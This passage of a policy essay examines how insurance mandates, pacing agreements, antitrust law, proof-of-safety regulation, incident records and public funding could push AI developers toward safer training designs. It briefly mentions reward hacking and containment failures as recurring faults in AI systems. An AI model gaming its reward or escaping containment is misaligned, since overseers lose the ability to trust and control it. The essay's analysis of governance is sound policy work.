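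Insurers can charge risky policyholders more, leave them with part of each loss, monitor them or refuse to cover them. Trout finds that these measures have the most potential where a catastrophe would harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. He also gives several reasons AI developers may take too little care, including that safety research is expensive to start, that its results spread to competitors, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

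Trout does not expect the market alone to solve this, since insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks. He proposes that governments require the few largest developers to insure against them, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The rule would bar a developer from relying on an insurer it set up only for itself.

Nuclear power is a partial precedent for regulating AI through insurance. American reactor operators must carry private insurance and help pay for a serious accident at any other operator's plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law caps what the industry must pay, which leaves the public exposed to losses from the largest accidents. Sceptics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

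Insurers would probably reward safeguards such as monitors before they rewarded alternative designs. An insurer can easily check whether a monitor is running, but it would need strong evidence before it lowered the premium for a new training objective. If a trial convinced an insurer that a design cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%, the expected loss, and so the fair premium, would fall by $500 million a year. That saving would easily pay for small trials, though not for a long delay to a flagship model. A mutual insurer would have more reason than any one developer to fund such trials, because it would benefit no matter which member used the results.

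### Agreements to slow down

Liability could make an agreement between competing developers easier to keep. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back together if they bore some of society's losses as well as their own. However, liability does not protect a careful developer from competitors that move faster.

Calls for such an agreement grew during 2026. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. Amodei's first essay on the subject followed on 12 September, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out its three steps:

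1. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. A model that reached a certain level of hacking ability, for instance, would have to pass specified alignment checks before the company developed it further.
3. Democratic and non-democratic governments agree on limits that inspectors can verify.

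Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei's rivals endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. But endorsing a proposal is easy, and the second and third steps depend on other people agreeing.

The second step could affect the choice of design in two ways. Amodei suggested that companies might agree to limit the nature and structure of their training runs, which could include limits on how they use reinforcement learning. And if every developer had to stop at the same checkpoint, a developer could use the time to try a different training method without falling behind the others. But a developer could also pass the checks by improving the conventional method, and most would probably try that first.

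The evaluators in the first step could also help. Outsiders can't currently tell whether a developer has privately tried an alternative design and found that it doesn't work. An evaluator with access to the developer's experiments could inform them, if the terms of access allowed it.

Another kind of agreement, based on Tan's model, would have the winner promise to share its gains. In the example above, if the follower were sure of receiving 40% of the benefits, players would need no collateral to wait until AGI was worth 62.5. Tan recommends combining such a promise with inspections. Inspections can calm a race while deployment is still distant, but a company that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. The difficulty is getting the winner to give away 40% of an enormous prize as promised.

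An agreement would still be needed even if safety research progressed faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But they also find that, under one simple assumption about how risk grows, firms may still race when the danger is low enough, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Competition law and joint safety work

An agreement to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as simple deals to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a promise to slow AI development as a limit on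 output. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defence for restricting competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected that argument.

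Legal doubt can discourage even lawful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. He lists ways developers could cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause at certain thresholds. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share some safety information.

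In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The main objection to an antitrust exemption is that it would benefit the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, who objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes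 with those companies, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also criticizes the request for an exemption, calling it "a ruse".

This objection is strong against a deal that limits computing power or release timing, which could preserve the leaders' positions and profits. It is much weaker against joint research, especially if the companies publish the results for smaller competitors to use.

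Several officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, as saying the law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety and security. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

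The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to break competition law by sharing technical information about threats. That statement would be a good model for guidance on sharing reports of misaligned behaviour, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

The question was still open in mid-November. Most of the competition experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition.

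Competition law reasonably explains why developers haven't agreed to slow down, but it doesn't explain well why they haven't tested alternative designs. Two developers could train small models with MONA or the Scientist AI objective, compare them with conventional models and publish the results, without any agreement about their products. Holland & Knight point out that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research partial protection.

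### Rules that require evidence of safety

Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous before they can remove it. A rule requiring developers to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it would reverse this burden, and could help alternative designs whose safety is easier to demonstrate. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for its own training, but a law could apply the same standard to every developer.

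| Measure | Legal force | Evidence involved | Possible effect on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines and power to remove a model from the market | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Indirect, if a developer cannot otherwise control a serious risk |
| Illinois audit law | Binding | Outside audits | Indirect, if auditors question the training method |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Depends on what each company chooses to examine |

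The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Felstead cites these duties as an example of regulation that raises safety standards across the industry. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

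The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. But 3% of a year's turnover is only about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected a new design to delay its main product by eight months would find it cheaper to pay the fine. Losing access to the European market is a much more serious threat, though the Commission might hesitate to remove a product that many European businesses depend on.

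Illinois relies on outside auditors, who can check whether a company does what it claims. Auditors normally compare a company's conduct with a standard. If that standard covers only testing, monitoring and security, a developer can pass the audit without considering another way of training its models.

President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it could still spread good practice among the companies that signed. However, a company under pressure from a competitor could abandon it when it was most needed.

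None of the three prescribes a training method, and regulators have good reason to avoid doing so. A law requiring the safest design known in 2024 might have kept developers using a design that researchers have since improved on. A better rule might require developers to test at least one alternative against their current method and explain their choice. A regulator would not need to know which design was best, and a developer could keep the conventional method if the evidence supported it.

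The strongest objection to demanding proof of safety is that nobody can yet provide it. Tests can't establish that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so a strict standard might stop all frontier development, while a loose one would produce reassuring documents without much added safety. Close supervision can also fail, as it did when supervisors working inside large American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

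Better records of failures would make any of these rules more useful. On 13 October, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models, record every security incident in which containment failed, and eventually publish the reports. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international board that would also regulate the testing and release of models (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

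Containment standards would mainly improve safeguards. The incident records could do more to encourage alternative designs, because they would show which faults keep returning after developers think they have fixed them. If reward hacking kept causing breaches despite better training environments, that would strengthen the case for replacing the training method.

### Public money for alternative designs

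A government could pay for the research that companies have too little reason to fund. Suppose a $10 billion programme had a 10% chance of producing a design that developers would adopt, and that the design would cut the chance of a $15 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit would be $15 billion, so the programme would be worthwhile even though it would probably fail. A company that could lose at most $1.5 trillion would expect to save only $1.5 billion, so it would not fund the programme.

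Much of the value of research on alternative safety designs comes from knowledge that every developer can use, including knowledge that a design does not work. A public funder could require researchers to publish their results, whereas a company might keep a useful result secret or abandon the project when its priorities changed.

Governments have begun to fund alternative designs, through Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the support that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. This money can pay for tests only on small models. If a design worked well in them, someone would still have to find much more money to learn whether it worked in large ones.

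A government could go further and build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare "in some environments". UChicago Harris says that a public project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to move more carefully. It adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

In the same model, the race becomes more dangerous as more firms join it, which is a reason for caution. In the simpler model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a sixth ordinary competitor raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83% when each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A public project would help only if it stayed more careful than the others, and a government that feared losing to China might find it as hard to stay careful as a company does.

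Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This would help developers pay for a safer design, but it would also give a few companies the protected position that Ferguson and Gomez fear.

Governments can also back the wrong design, as the US government may have done with light-water reactors. A funder could reduce this risk by supporting several alternatives, testing them against the same conventional model and dropping those that performed badly.

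Even a successful programme would remove only the cost of development. If the resulting design made a model slower or less capable, a private developer that adopted it would still be at a disadvantage against competitors. But regulators, insurers and courts could then cite a working alternative, and a developer would find it much harder to argue that add-on safeguards were the most anyone could reasonably expect.
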